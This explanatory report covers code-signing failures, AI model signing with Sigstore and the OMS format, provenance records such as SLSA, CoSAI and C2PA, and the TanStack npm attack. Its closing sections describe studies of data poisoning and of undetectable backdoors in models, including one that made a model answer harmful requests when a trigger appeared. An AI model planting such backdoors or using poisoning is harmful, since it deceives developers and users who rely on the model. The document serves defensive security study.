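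One ghost certificate, issued in 2016, had signed more than 60 harmless programs before it began to appear on malware. Shortly before it expired, it signed a file linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows blocks that file, but the researchers found that other malware signed with the certificate still passed the check.

The number of ghost certificates will grow as more intermediate CAs expire, unless the design changes. The standards don't strictly require CAs to sign revocations with the certificate that issued them, so Zhao and colleagues propose that CAs use a separate key, which they could replace when necessary. Microsoft would have to change Windows to accept revocations signed with that key. A signing system for AI models could have the same fault if it accepted old timestamps, since organisations may keep using a model long after the CA's certificate expires.

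### Counting stolen keys

Zhao and colleagues classed only 284 of the 23,252 certificates from public CAs as cases of stolen keys, a category that also includes cases where attackers used a publisher's signing machine. They attributed another 193 to attackers who had posed as real companies or people, and 125 to attackers who had invented an identity. The other 22,650, or 97 per cent, have no known cause.

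The researchers counted a key as stolen if a CA gave "key compromise" as the reason for revoking its certificate. They extended the label to certificates with the same public key or a matching name, which accounts for 159 of the 284. A stolen key whose certificate was never revoked could therefore be counted only if that certificate matched one already labeled.

The reasons CAs give for revocation are also unreliable. Kotzias and colleagues found that two CAs accounted for all the revocations marked as key compromise in 2015, and that about 30 per cent of those certificates had signed malware rather than adware. They thought it unlikely that malware publishers had reported the theft of their own keys. CAs can also give a different reason when a key may have been compromised. eMudhra cited "cessation of operation" when it revoked eight CAs whose keys might have leaked, and Zhao and colleagues'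 method would leave a certificate with that reason unexplained. The 284 could therefore include frauds and omit real thefts. Zhao and colleagues argue that newer industry rules have made the stated reasons more reliable, and CAs now give specific reasons more often.

Attackers can also buy a certificate instead of stealing a key. Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) studied four leading sellers in the underground market. *The Broken Shield* reports that they found prices of $350 to $1,000 for an ordinary code-signing certificate and $1,600 to $3,000 for an extended validation certificate. About 60 per cent of the abused certificates in their data had signed malware within a month of issue. They took this as a sign that CAs were increasingly issuing certificates directly to people who meant to abuse them, since a key stolen from an established publisher would often be older.

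No study gives the chance that a publisher will lose its key in a given year. Researchers would need to know how many publishers hold signing keys and how many have lost one, and neither number is available. The count of malware also depends on how it is defined. When Kim, Kwon and Dumitras required detection by five antivirus engines instead of 20, their count rose from 189 files to 1,136.

All these studies cover Windows and can include only malware that antivirus engines eventually detected. They are most likely to miss a careful thief who rarely uses a stolen key. Malware as rare as Stuxnet's JMicron driver could easily be missing from a collection of three million files.

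## Model signing and what a valid signature proves

Most of the thefts described so far involved a key that its owner had kept for months or years. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a free program that can sign AI models without such a key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need signatures. The team that trains a model is usually not the team that uses it, and the files often travel between them through a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle that stores models for others to download. Users of these hubs had no way to tell whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained.

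In June 2025 the project published its file format as the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, so that other programs could make and check compatible signatures.

### Signing a list of hashes

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describe how the program signs a model:

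1. It hashes every file in the model's directory, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and whatever a user needs to check them, such as a certificate, into one small file. This file travels beside the model, whose own files stay as they were.

To check the model, the user's computer hashes the files it received and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It also verifies the signature on the manifest and checks that the signer is the one the user expected.

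Red Hat explains why simpler signing methods work poorly for models. If developers signed a model as one large package, they would have to repackage and re-sign tens of gigabytes after changing a single settings file. If they signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases into a model that nobody had tested. A signed manifest lets users verify both the contents of the files and that they belong together.

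Suppose a fictional developer, Northlab, releases a model as three files, and someone tampers with the tokenizer, the file that converts text into the numbers the model works with. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Yes |
| config.json | 40b9… | 40b9… | Yes |
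| tokenizer.json | e2d5… | 913a… | No |

The computer rejects the whole model, although the weights are intact. The attacker could write the new hash, 913a…, into the manifest, but then Northlab's signature would no longer match the manifest. A missing file also makes the check fail. When Red Hat's engineers deleted the settings file from a signed copy of IBM's Granite model, they got the message "Signature mismatch".

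The attacker's remaining option is to sign the altered manifest under another identity. All three hashes then match and the signature is valid, but the signer is release@north-lab.example instead of Northlab's real address, release@northlab.example. Only comparing the signer with the expected identity can catch this, so the verification command requires the user to supply that identity and the login service that should have authenticated it. The check will still succeed if the user copies the identity from the attacker's download page.

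### Three kinds of signing key

A developer can sign the manifest with a long-lived key and publish the matching public key. This needs no outside company, but it recreates the situation at Nvidia in 2022, where a copied key was useful for years. Developers can also use a certificate from a certificate authority (CA), either public or internal to their company. This gives the user a name that the CA has checked, but it brings the difficulties of issuing and revoking certificates. With either method, the program supports keys held in a hardware security module (HSM), according to the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*.

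The project recommends a third method, Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF backs. Each signature gets a new key and a new certificate:

1. The developer's computer creates a key pair.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub. An automated build presents a token that identifies its workflow instead.
3. Sigstore's CA, called Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate linking the new public key to that account or workflow. The certificate lasts ten minutes.
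4. The computer signs the manifest and discards the secret key.
5. Sigstore's transparency log, called Rekor, records the signature and the certificate. It returns a dated proof of the entry, which goes into the signature file.

A user can check the model years later because the log entry acts as a trusted timestamp, showing that the developer signed the model while the certificate was valid.

| | Long-lived key | CA certificate | Sigstore |
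|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must know beforehand | The publisher's public key | The publisher's name and a trusted root CA | The publisher's account or workflow, and Sigstore's own public keys |
| What an impostor needs | The key, or use of the signing machine | The same, or a certificate issued by mistake | Brief control of the account or workflow |
| Public record of misuse | None | None for the signature | An entry in the log |

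### How the log works, and who reads it

A transparency log has to let a user confirm that one entry is present without downloading the rest. It does this with a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. In a log with four entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then hashes them in pairs:

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(a ‖ b)

The symbol ‖ means placing one value after another. The operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains the third entry, the operator supplies h₄ and a. The user hashes the entry to get h₃, computes b and then the root, and checks that the result matches the signed root. This proof needs two hashes for a log with four entries and about 30 for a log with a billion, which is less than a kilobyte.

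If the log's operator altered or removed an old entry, the log's root hash would change. Anyone who has kept an earlier signed root can therefore ask for proof that the current tree still contains everything the earlier one did. But a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the victims of a forgery and another to everyone else. People in different places can detect this only by comparing the roots they have received.

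The log accepts any entry with a proper certificate and signature, including one made by an intruder. An insider who controls the release workflow can sign a model, and the model will pass every user's check until someone spots the entry. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it presents monitoring of the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. An early package page, PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, more accurately advises signers to watch the log for their own identity. Sigstore was still developing a program to help with this when the page was written.

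Watching the log also requires a reliable list of genuine releases. A company that publishes three models a year would quickly notice a fourth entry, but one whose build system signs hundreds of test versions a day might miss an extra one unless it automatically checks entries against the list.

The log is more useful than anything available for ordinary code signing, where investigators had no public list to search after the eMudhra failure. Users who check a Sigstore signature require proof that it is in the log, so an impostor must leave an entry to deceive them. The log reduces privacy, since a developer's email address may remain in the public log permanently. A company can avoid this by running a private Sigstore service, but then outsiders can't look for forgeries on its behalf.

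### From stolen keys to stolen logins

Sigstore doesn't leave old keys on a company's network, where thieves could find them as they did Nvidia's. A thief who copied a Sigstore key from a computer's memory would have at most ten minutes to use it.

An attacker can still target whatever is able to obtain the certificate, by tricking a developer into giving up a login or running malware inside the build. If OpenAI had used Sigstore in March 2026, the malicious Axios package in its workflow might have requested a certificate in the workflow's name and signed a file. OpenAI could then have searched Sigstore's log for signatures it didn't recognise. No key would have remained exposed after the job ended, so OpenAI would not have needed to disable its older applications for that reason.

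The certificate's short lifetime does not limit how long a forged signature remains valid. If an intruder signs a model during the ten minutes the certificate is valid, the model will still pass verification in 2030, for the same reason that timestamped malware passes on Windows after its certificate expires.

### Withdrawing a bad model

Suppose an intruder gains access to a developer's build system for an afternoon and signs a doctored model. The developer finds the log entry a week later, after a few thousand organisations have downloaded the model. Revoking the certificate has no effect because it expired on the day of the signing, and the checking program is designed to accept signatures whose certificates have since expired.

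To stop these organisations from loading the model, the developer would need to add its hashes to a signed list of withdrawn models, and every computer with a copy of the model would have to receive that list and check it before loading. The OMS introduction by Maruseac and colleagues does not describe this process. Its checking commands take the model, the signature, and an expected signer or root certificate, but no list of withdrawn models.

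A developer with a CA certificate can ask the CA to revoke it, but this would help only users whose software checks for revocation. With Sigstore, the nearest equivalent is to abandon the compromised identity, sign future models from a different account or workflow, and tell users to reject the old identity. As with a hard revocation, users would then reject every good model the old identity had signed. They could instead accept its signatures only up to a certain date in the log, with the same risk of choosing the wrong date.

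Sigstore's records would let the developer withdraw only the forged signatures. When Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate in 2010, that one certificate covered an unknown number of files, so Verisign had to choose a cutoff date. Sigstore issues a certificate for each signature, and its log lists every signature made in an identity's name, so the developer could go through the afternoon's entries and pick out the forged ones. Sigstore's launch post mentions an aim to automate much of the response to a compromise, and a standard format for withdrawal notices would fit that aim.

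Withdrawal also matters for models that the developer signed in good faith. Someone who controls a download site could offer last year's model, which still has a serious flaw that the developer has since fixed. The old model would pass verification because its hashes match and the signer is correct. BlackLotus exploited the same gap by bringing its own copies of Microsoft's old start-up programs. To prevent this, a user must ask for a particular version or for the exact hashes the developer currently recommends.

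### Four premises

A successful check supports one conclusion: the files that the computer is about to load are identical to the ones the expected publisher signed. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Nobody except the publisher could use the signing key or, with Sigstore, the account or workflow behind it.
2. The user knew the publisher's correct identity before making the check.
3. The computer checked the same files that it loads, at the time of loading.
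4. The hash function and the signature algorithm are sound.

A valid signature does not prove that a model is safe. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the model-signing specification, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack. The attackers added a backdoor to the software before SolarWinds signed it, and the backdoor went undetected for months partly because the signature was valid.

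If an outsider can sign as the publisher, a forged model passes verification and nothing in the files reveals the forgery. With Sigstore, preventing this depends on several organisations besides the publisher. Storm-0558 forged login tokens with a key from Microsoft's identity service. A thief with a similar key from a login service that Sigstore accepts could obtain certificates for any account there. A thief with the key of Sigstore's own certificate authority could issue certificates without any login. Either way, the certificates would still have to go through the log, so the victims could find them.

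The identity premise is harder to establish than it looks. A CA certificate contains a verified company name, while a Sigstore certificate may contain only an email address or the web address of a workflow, so the user has to learn from another source that the address belongs to the developer. NVIDIA publishes a certificate for this purpose, which works for one large company with a well-known website. It is less clear how users should learn the right identity for each of fifty small developers on a hub, or find out when one moves to a new account. A program that accepts a valid signature from anyone protects only against accidental damage, because an attacker can sign too.

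Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues recommend checking the signature each time somebody uses the model: when a developer uploads it to a hub, when a company deploys it, and when another team trains a new model from it. A check at download does not detect a file that an intruder replaces on the company's server a month later. According to Sigstore's launch post, users can rely on the hub's check instead of making their own. The hub's check covers the upload, but it does not protect against tampering between the hub and the user or by an intruder at the hub.

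Hashing takes time, which gives operators a reason to skip the check. At 2 gigabytes per second, a 14-gigabyte model takes 7 seconds and a 2-terabyte model takes almost 17 minutes. A service that starts extra machines when demand rises could not easily accept the longer delay. The signing program can hash large files in pieces, and splitting the work among many processor cores reduces the delay to a minute or two if the storage can supply data fast enough.

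### When the algorithm weakens

An attacker who can break the mathematics behind a signature can forge one without the publisher's key or account. For example, Flame, an espionage program that researchers discovered in 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East, had a signature that appeared to be Microsoft's, although nobody had stolen a Microsoft key.

A Microsoft licensing service automatically issued certificates to customers' servers and signed them using MD5, an old hash function. Researchers had known since 2004 how to create two different inputs with the same MD5 hash, and in 2008 a group of them publicly used this method to forge a CA certificate. The makers of the Flame malware prepared two certificates with the same hash. One was an ordinary licensing certificate that the service would sign, and the other allowed its holder to sign Windows programs. The service's signature on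 the first certificate was therefore also valid on the second. Flame used the second certificate to pose as a Windows update, and Microsoft revoked the CA certificates involved in June 2012.

Microsoft had stronger hash functions by then, but one service still used MD5, and that endangered every computer that trusted its certificates. A program that verifies model signatures is vulnerable in the same way if it still accepts an old algorithm to support older models. Nobody has published a comparable attack on SHA-256.

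The signature algorithm itself can also fail. RSA, one of the oldest and most common, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key. Researchers test this difficulty by trying to factor published challenge numbers. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the record, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice within 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, and then Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one with the help of the company's model Claude and published the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

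*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the second record took ten days and about as much computation as 30 graphics processors do in a year. Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on those processors, so the advance was more in engineering than in mathematics. Keys in current use are much larger. The usual minimum is 2,048 bits, and the CA/Browser Forum requires 3,072 for RSA code-signing keys.

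The standard formula for the number field sieve, the best published factoring method, gives a rough estimate of how much harder larger numbers are to factor. A 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times the work of an 896-bit one, or around 900 GPU-years. An organisation with 10,000 suitable processors could do that in about a month, so any old device that still trusts a 1,024-bit key is in danger. A 2,048-bit number needs about 35 billion times the work of the 896-bit one, or a trillion GPU-years. Faster hardware alone won't make that feasible, though a better method might.

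An attacker can sometimes forge a signature without finding the key. In *New Attack Against RSA*, Schneier (2026) describes researchers who forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures in five months, using 1,380 core-years of computing. Their method, first published in 2007, works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that signing software normally adds.

### The December 2026 announcement

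On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so a software update to the same algorithm can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that NIST chose to resist quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

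Outsiders have used an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier to try to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, thought RSA and the larger curve P-384 might serve as a stopgap. The inference relies on the NSA's instruction to organisations to look for algorithms outside its approved list. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA normally approves only one algorithm of each type. An algorithm's absence from the list therefore does not prove that it is weak.

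Soghoian (2026) collects other hints in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, including Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers, unlike most people, call an algorithm broken when an attack takes fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If it took 2⁶⁰, the same machine would need about a second. Nothing public shows where in this range the discovery lies, or confirms that it concerns P-256.

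An attack that could compute P-256 private keys would threaten model signatures, because Sigstore's signing program creates P-256 keys by default. Sigstore's ten-minute certificates would give some protection. If an attacker took a day to compute a key, its certificate would have expired, and the attacker could not get a log entry dated within those ten minutes. The greater danger is to the long-lived keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log. An attacker with the log's key could forge the dated proof, and a user checking the model offline could not detect the forgery. A developer's own long-lived P-256 key would also lack the protection of a short certificate.

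Publishers can prepare without knowing which algorithm is affected. Signatures made with ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, are 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, negligible beside any model, and a developer could supply one alongside the old kind. Replacing the public keys on the computers that check signatures is harder. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* notes that signature keys tend to last longer than encryption keys and are used in more places, which makes them harder to replace and more attractive to attack. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with their most critical systems.

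Models already in use need new signatures too, and the developer has to make them before anyone can forge the old kind. Once forgery is possible, a user cannot tell a genuine signature from 2025 from a backdated forgery unless a log or timestamp authority using a secure algorithm recorded the original.

### How many models carry signatures

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. It signs every model in its NGC catalogue just before publishing it, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. It has also begun to use the format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load (NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*). NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares checksums, which are hashes used to detect faulty downloads. But customers have to install and run the tools themselves to check a model's signature, so presumably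 many never do.

Progress at the large public hubs has been slower. The 2025 launch post suggested that Hugging Face and Kaggle could build in the signing program to check models on arrival or sign unsigned ones. HiddenLayer later reported that Google, which owns Kaggle, was working on a prototype. In October 2025, the package page still classed the program as alpha (early-stage) software, although its version number had passed 1.0.

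*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) compared Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, with the Python Package Index (PyPI), Docker Hub and Hugging Face. Maven Central requires signatures, and nearly all its packages had them. Signatures were rare in the other three, where signing was optional. A registry's rules had a large effect on how many publishers signed, while news of attacks on the software supply chain had little. Publishers who started signing usually continued. Better tools increased the share of signatures that users could verify.

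For years PyPI let publishers upload signatures made with PGP, an old system of long-lived personal keys, but the quality of these signatures was a serious problem. In *Removing PGP from PyPI* (2023), Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, reported that publishers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures over three years, made with 1,069 different keys. Many of the keys were missing from public directories, and only 36 per cent could be meaningfully checked. Even if these checkable keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3 per cent of the files uploaded in those years. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures.

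With Sigstore, users do not have to search for missing public keys, because the certificate comes with the signature, but nothing forces them to verify that signature. Rekor records who signs but not who verifies, so nobody can count the users who load a model without checking its signature.

The launch post proposes building signing into training software such as PyTorch, so that saving a model would also sign it. The loading function could also check signatures automatically. It would need the expected signer's identity for each model, and if it refused unsigned models by default, it would at first reject most models on the public hubs.

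## Provenance records and tampering before signing

The SolarWinds attack showed that a signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the developer signed. With a model, an attacker could tamper with the training data or the machines used for training. To judge how a model was made, a user needs a provenance record, which is a signed statement of the inputs, the process and the party responsible.

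Google (2023) proposed that AI developers adopt the kind of provenance records that software makers already use. It treated training as a build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, and training data as a dependency, an outside component that goes into the program. Google argued that records were necessary because people can't tell by inspecting a finished model whether someone has given it bad behaviour.

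### What the records state

Google had in mind the format defined by SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification. A SLSA record identifies who or what built a file, the process used and the main inputs. The strength of a record depends on how well the build platform, such as GitHub Actions, protects it. SLSA's *Build* track defines four levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
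|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record exists, perhaps unsigned or incomplete | Honest mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

Forging a provenance record is trivial at SLSA level 1. At level 2 it takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy, according to SLSA, and at level 3 it should be beyond most attackers. A user or package registry compares the record with the expected values and can reject a program that didn't come from the official source code.

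SLSA does not address a producer who makes malicious software on purpose. Each level also describes a single build, so a program with a level 3 record may contain components that have no record. The platform lists those components only on a best-effort basis.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, adapted the idea to models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), approved that September, describes three sorts of signed claim:

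- **Integrity:** model X has this hash.
- **Provenance:** model X came from process P with inputs I.
- **Property:** model X has a certain property, such as a particular score on a test.

Each claim names its signer. Users decide which signers to believe and can stop believing one who turns out to have lied, but this doesn't help anyone discover the lie. CoSAI also recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. If the two sets of hashes differ and nobody can explain why, the developer knows to look for tampering in that period.

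The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for signed records of the origin of photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies these records to models. A model's record lists datasets and other models as "ingredients", each with its hash. A dataset can have its own record, which includes how the developer split it into training and test data, because an attacker can harm a model by changing that split or the order of the data. The record for an AI-generated picture can list the model as an ingredient, so a viewer could trace the picture back to the training data.

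The hash of a dataset can reveal only changes made after someone computed it. C2PA presents the hash as a way to verify that a poisoning attack has not modified the dataset, but if the dataset already contained malicious documents, the hash covers them too.

The three schemes leave outsiders able to check some steps much better than others.

| Stage | Who makes the claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
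| Collecting data | The dataset's compiler | Anyone with the same data can compare hashes |
| Training | The training platform or the developer | Someone who can repeat the training or inspect the platform |
| Testing | The developer or an outside evaluator | Anyone with the model and the test |
| Publication | The developer | Any user who downloads the files |

For ordinary software, independent parties can sometimes repeat a build and compare the results bit for bit. Repeating the training of a large model is much less practical. Training on many processors often gives slightly different weights each time, because the processors add numbers in varying order and the rounding errors differ. Training also takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, it takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion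 tokens needs about 2 × 10²² operations. A processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 19 months for that, and nearly 8,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

Outsiders therefore have to trust the platform's record, which is most useful when someone other than the developer runs the platform. Google suggested in 2023 that developers could train small models on existing platforms that produce SLSA records. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) acknowledged that GitHub Actions might lack the hardware for larger models and pointed to cloud platforms instead. But a company that trains a model on its own cluster controls both the training and the system that records it. The record may still expose a dishonest employee if different employees run the training and the recording, but it gives outsiders little protection if the company itself is dishonest.

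### Fine-tuned, compressed and merged models

People rarely use a model exactly as its first developer released it. The original signature doesn't match an altered model, so CoSAI requires a new signature for every model made from another, whether by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), quantization (rounding the weights to save space) or distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs).

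Suppose Northlab, the fictional developer from the previous section, releases a signed model. A medical software company fine-tunes it on patient letters, and a volunteer quantizes the result to fit on a laptop. The laptop's owner has a file signed by the volunteer. To trace it back to Northlab, she needs the volunteer's record, which identifies the medical company's model by its hash, and then the medical company's record, which lists Northlab's model and the patient letters. She also has to decide whether she trusts all three signers. If the medical company kept no record, she can trace the file only as far as that company's model, however careful Northlab was.

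The volunteer's claim is the easiest to verify. Quantization can be a fixed calculation, so anyone with the medical company's model could repeat it with the same software and settings and compare hashes. The same is true of simple merging, which averages the weights of several models. Fine-tuning takes less computation to repeat than the original training, but the hashes may still not match, and others would need the patient letters, which the medical company could hardly publish.

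Merged models have several parents, and a record in C2PA's format could list each as an ingredient. C2PA has no guidance yet for ensembles, in which separate models work together to produce one output.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded with it. The base model's files don't change, so the developer's signature on them is still valid. A server that checks only this signature would accept a malicious adapter. C2PA allows an adapter's record to name the base model and the fine-tuning data, but the server also has to verify the adapter itself.

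Developers can record intermediate versions from a training run in the same way, listing for each one the previous version and the data used since. If two releases then behave badly, investigators can find the last version they have in common.

None of this stops a thief from hiding a model's origin. Someone who fine-tunes stolen weights can sign a record that omits the original model and falsely lists the new one as trained from scratch. The new hashes would not reveal the lie, although statistical tests of the model's origin might.

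### Valid records on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware caused OpenAI's second key exposure and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI.

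Three weaknesses made the attack possible. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from an outsider's proposed change with the project's privileges. That workflow shared a cache with the workflow that made releases, so the outsider's code could plant malware for the release workflow to load. The malware then found a login token in the release machine's memory. The attackers did not steal any npm publishing tokens, according to the maintainers' account in traeai's *Postmortem*. An outside researcher noticed the malicious versions within 20 minutes.

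SLSA (2026) reports that the provenance records that came with the packages were cryptographically valid and indistinguishable from those on genuine releases. They listed the right repository, workflow and branch. Sigstore had issued a certificate because the login token was real, so the attackers never needed a long-lived signing key.

Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, the company that detected the attack, described the records as valid at SLSA level 3. SLSA's maintainers say npm's built-in records reach only level 2, because the build platform does not have to isolate one build from another. Level 3 forbids a build from planting files in another's cache or reaching the platform's signing secrets, and both happened here. The maintainers have an obvious interest in defending their highest level, but SLSA's published rules support the correction. They also concede that valid records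 accompanied malware, which matters more than the level.

The records correctly named the repository and the workflow that had run, but they did not show that malware inside the workflow had published the packages. A user who checked only for the expected repository and workflow would have accepted the packages.

A level 3 platform would have blocked the route through the shared cache, but it would not have fixed the workflow that first ran the outsider's code. SLSA notes that attackers can use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials. Moving to level 3 on GitHub also requires developers to use a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

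Both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running. This clue was outside the provenance records, and standard tools for checking SLSA records do not check whether a run succeeded. An alarm for packages published during a failed run could have caught the attack within minutes. A model developer could set a similar alarm for any release that came from a failed or cancelled job.

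### How few documents can poison a model

An attacker may be able to tamper with a model without entering the developer's systems, because developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning means putting material into the training data to change how the model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

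In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1 per cent. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each. The number would grow with the training set, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three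 times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers chose a harmless behaviour that was easy to measure: the model should produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. They gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably damaged.

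The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work reliably in any model with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no clear protection. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

In smaller experiments with other behaviours, the researchers again found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present.

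These results make poisoning look more practical, but they don't establish that 250 documents could corrupt any model. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that attackers would mainly struggle to get their documents into the training set, and that the backdoor would then have to survive the developer's later training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

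A provenance record would not have revealed the poisoning to the model's developer. If a developer collected 250 poisoned documents from the web, hashed the dataset and trained on it with untouched software, every entry in the record would be correct. At 1,700 tokens per document, about one document in 600,000 would be malicious.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There are mathematical limits to how well developers and users can detect backdoors by testing a finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can return a classifier that seems normal but contains a backdoor for changing its answers.

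"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let M be an honestly trained model and M′ a backdoored one, and let T be a test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(M) = 1] − Pr[T(M′) = 1]| is negligible.

The test is then almost equally likely to flag either model, so its result is useless. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A difference is negligible if, as the backdoor's secret key gets longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length.

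Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the tester may see:

- **Answers only.** If the tester can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model, a trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Anyone who relies on model signing has already accepted that assumption.
- **Everything, including the weights and training data.** For certain simple classifiers that learn from randomly generated features, a trainer can plant a backdoor that remains undetectable even with this access. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems about lattices are hard to solve, an assumption related to the one behind the post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA.

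In the second result, the dishonest trainer can use exactly the algorithm and data that the customer specified, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. An accurate record of the code and dataset would therefore not reveal the backdoor. To rule out this attack, the record would also have to establish that the trainer did not choose the random numbers. Perhaps the trainer could take them from a public source after fixing the code and data, but someone would still have to confirm that the training had actually used them.

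The theorem's result for testers who can see the weights covers only a narrow family of classifiers, not the ordinary training of large language models. It also concerns a trainer who controls the training process, whereas someone who poisons web pages controls only a few documents in another party's data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. The theorem does not rule out an efficient test for backdoors that come from poisoned data.

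It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) that this works when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. In the easiest case, the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input x, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. A user who wants the answer for x can pick r at random, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has little chance of working. The user doesn't need to see the weights or know whether there is a backdoor.

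This defence requires the correct answers to have the right structure, such as being a linear function of the input, and the model to be accurate on most inputs. There is no reason to expect the correct response to a request for legal advice or for a computer program to be a linear function of the request. For language models, the theorem about removal is therefore more a reason for further research than a usable safeguard.

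### Using a record after an incident

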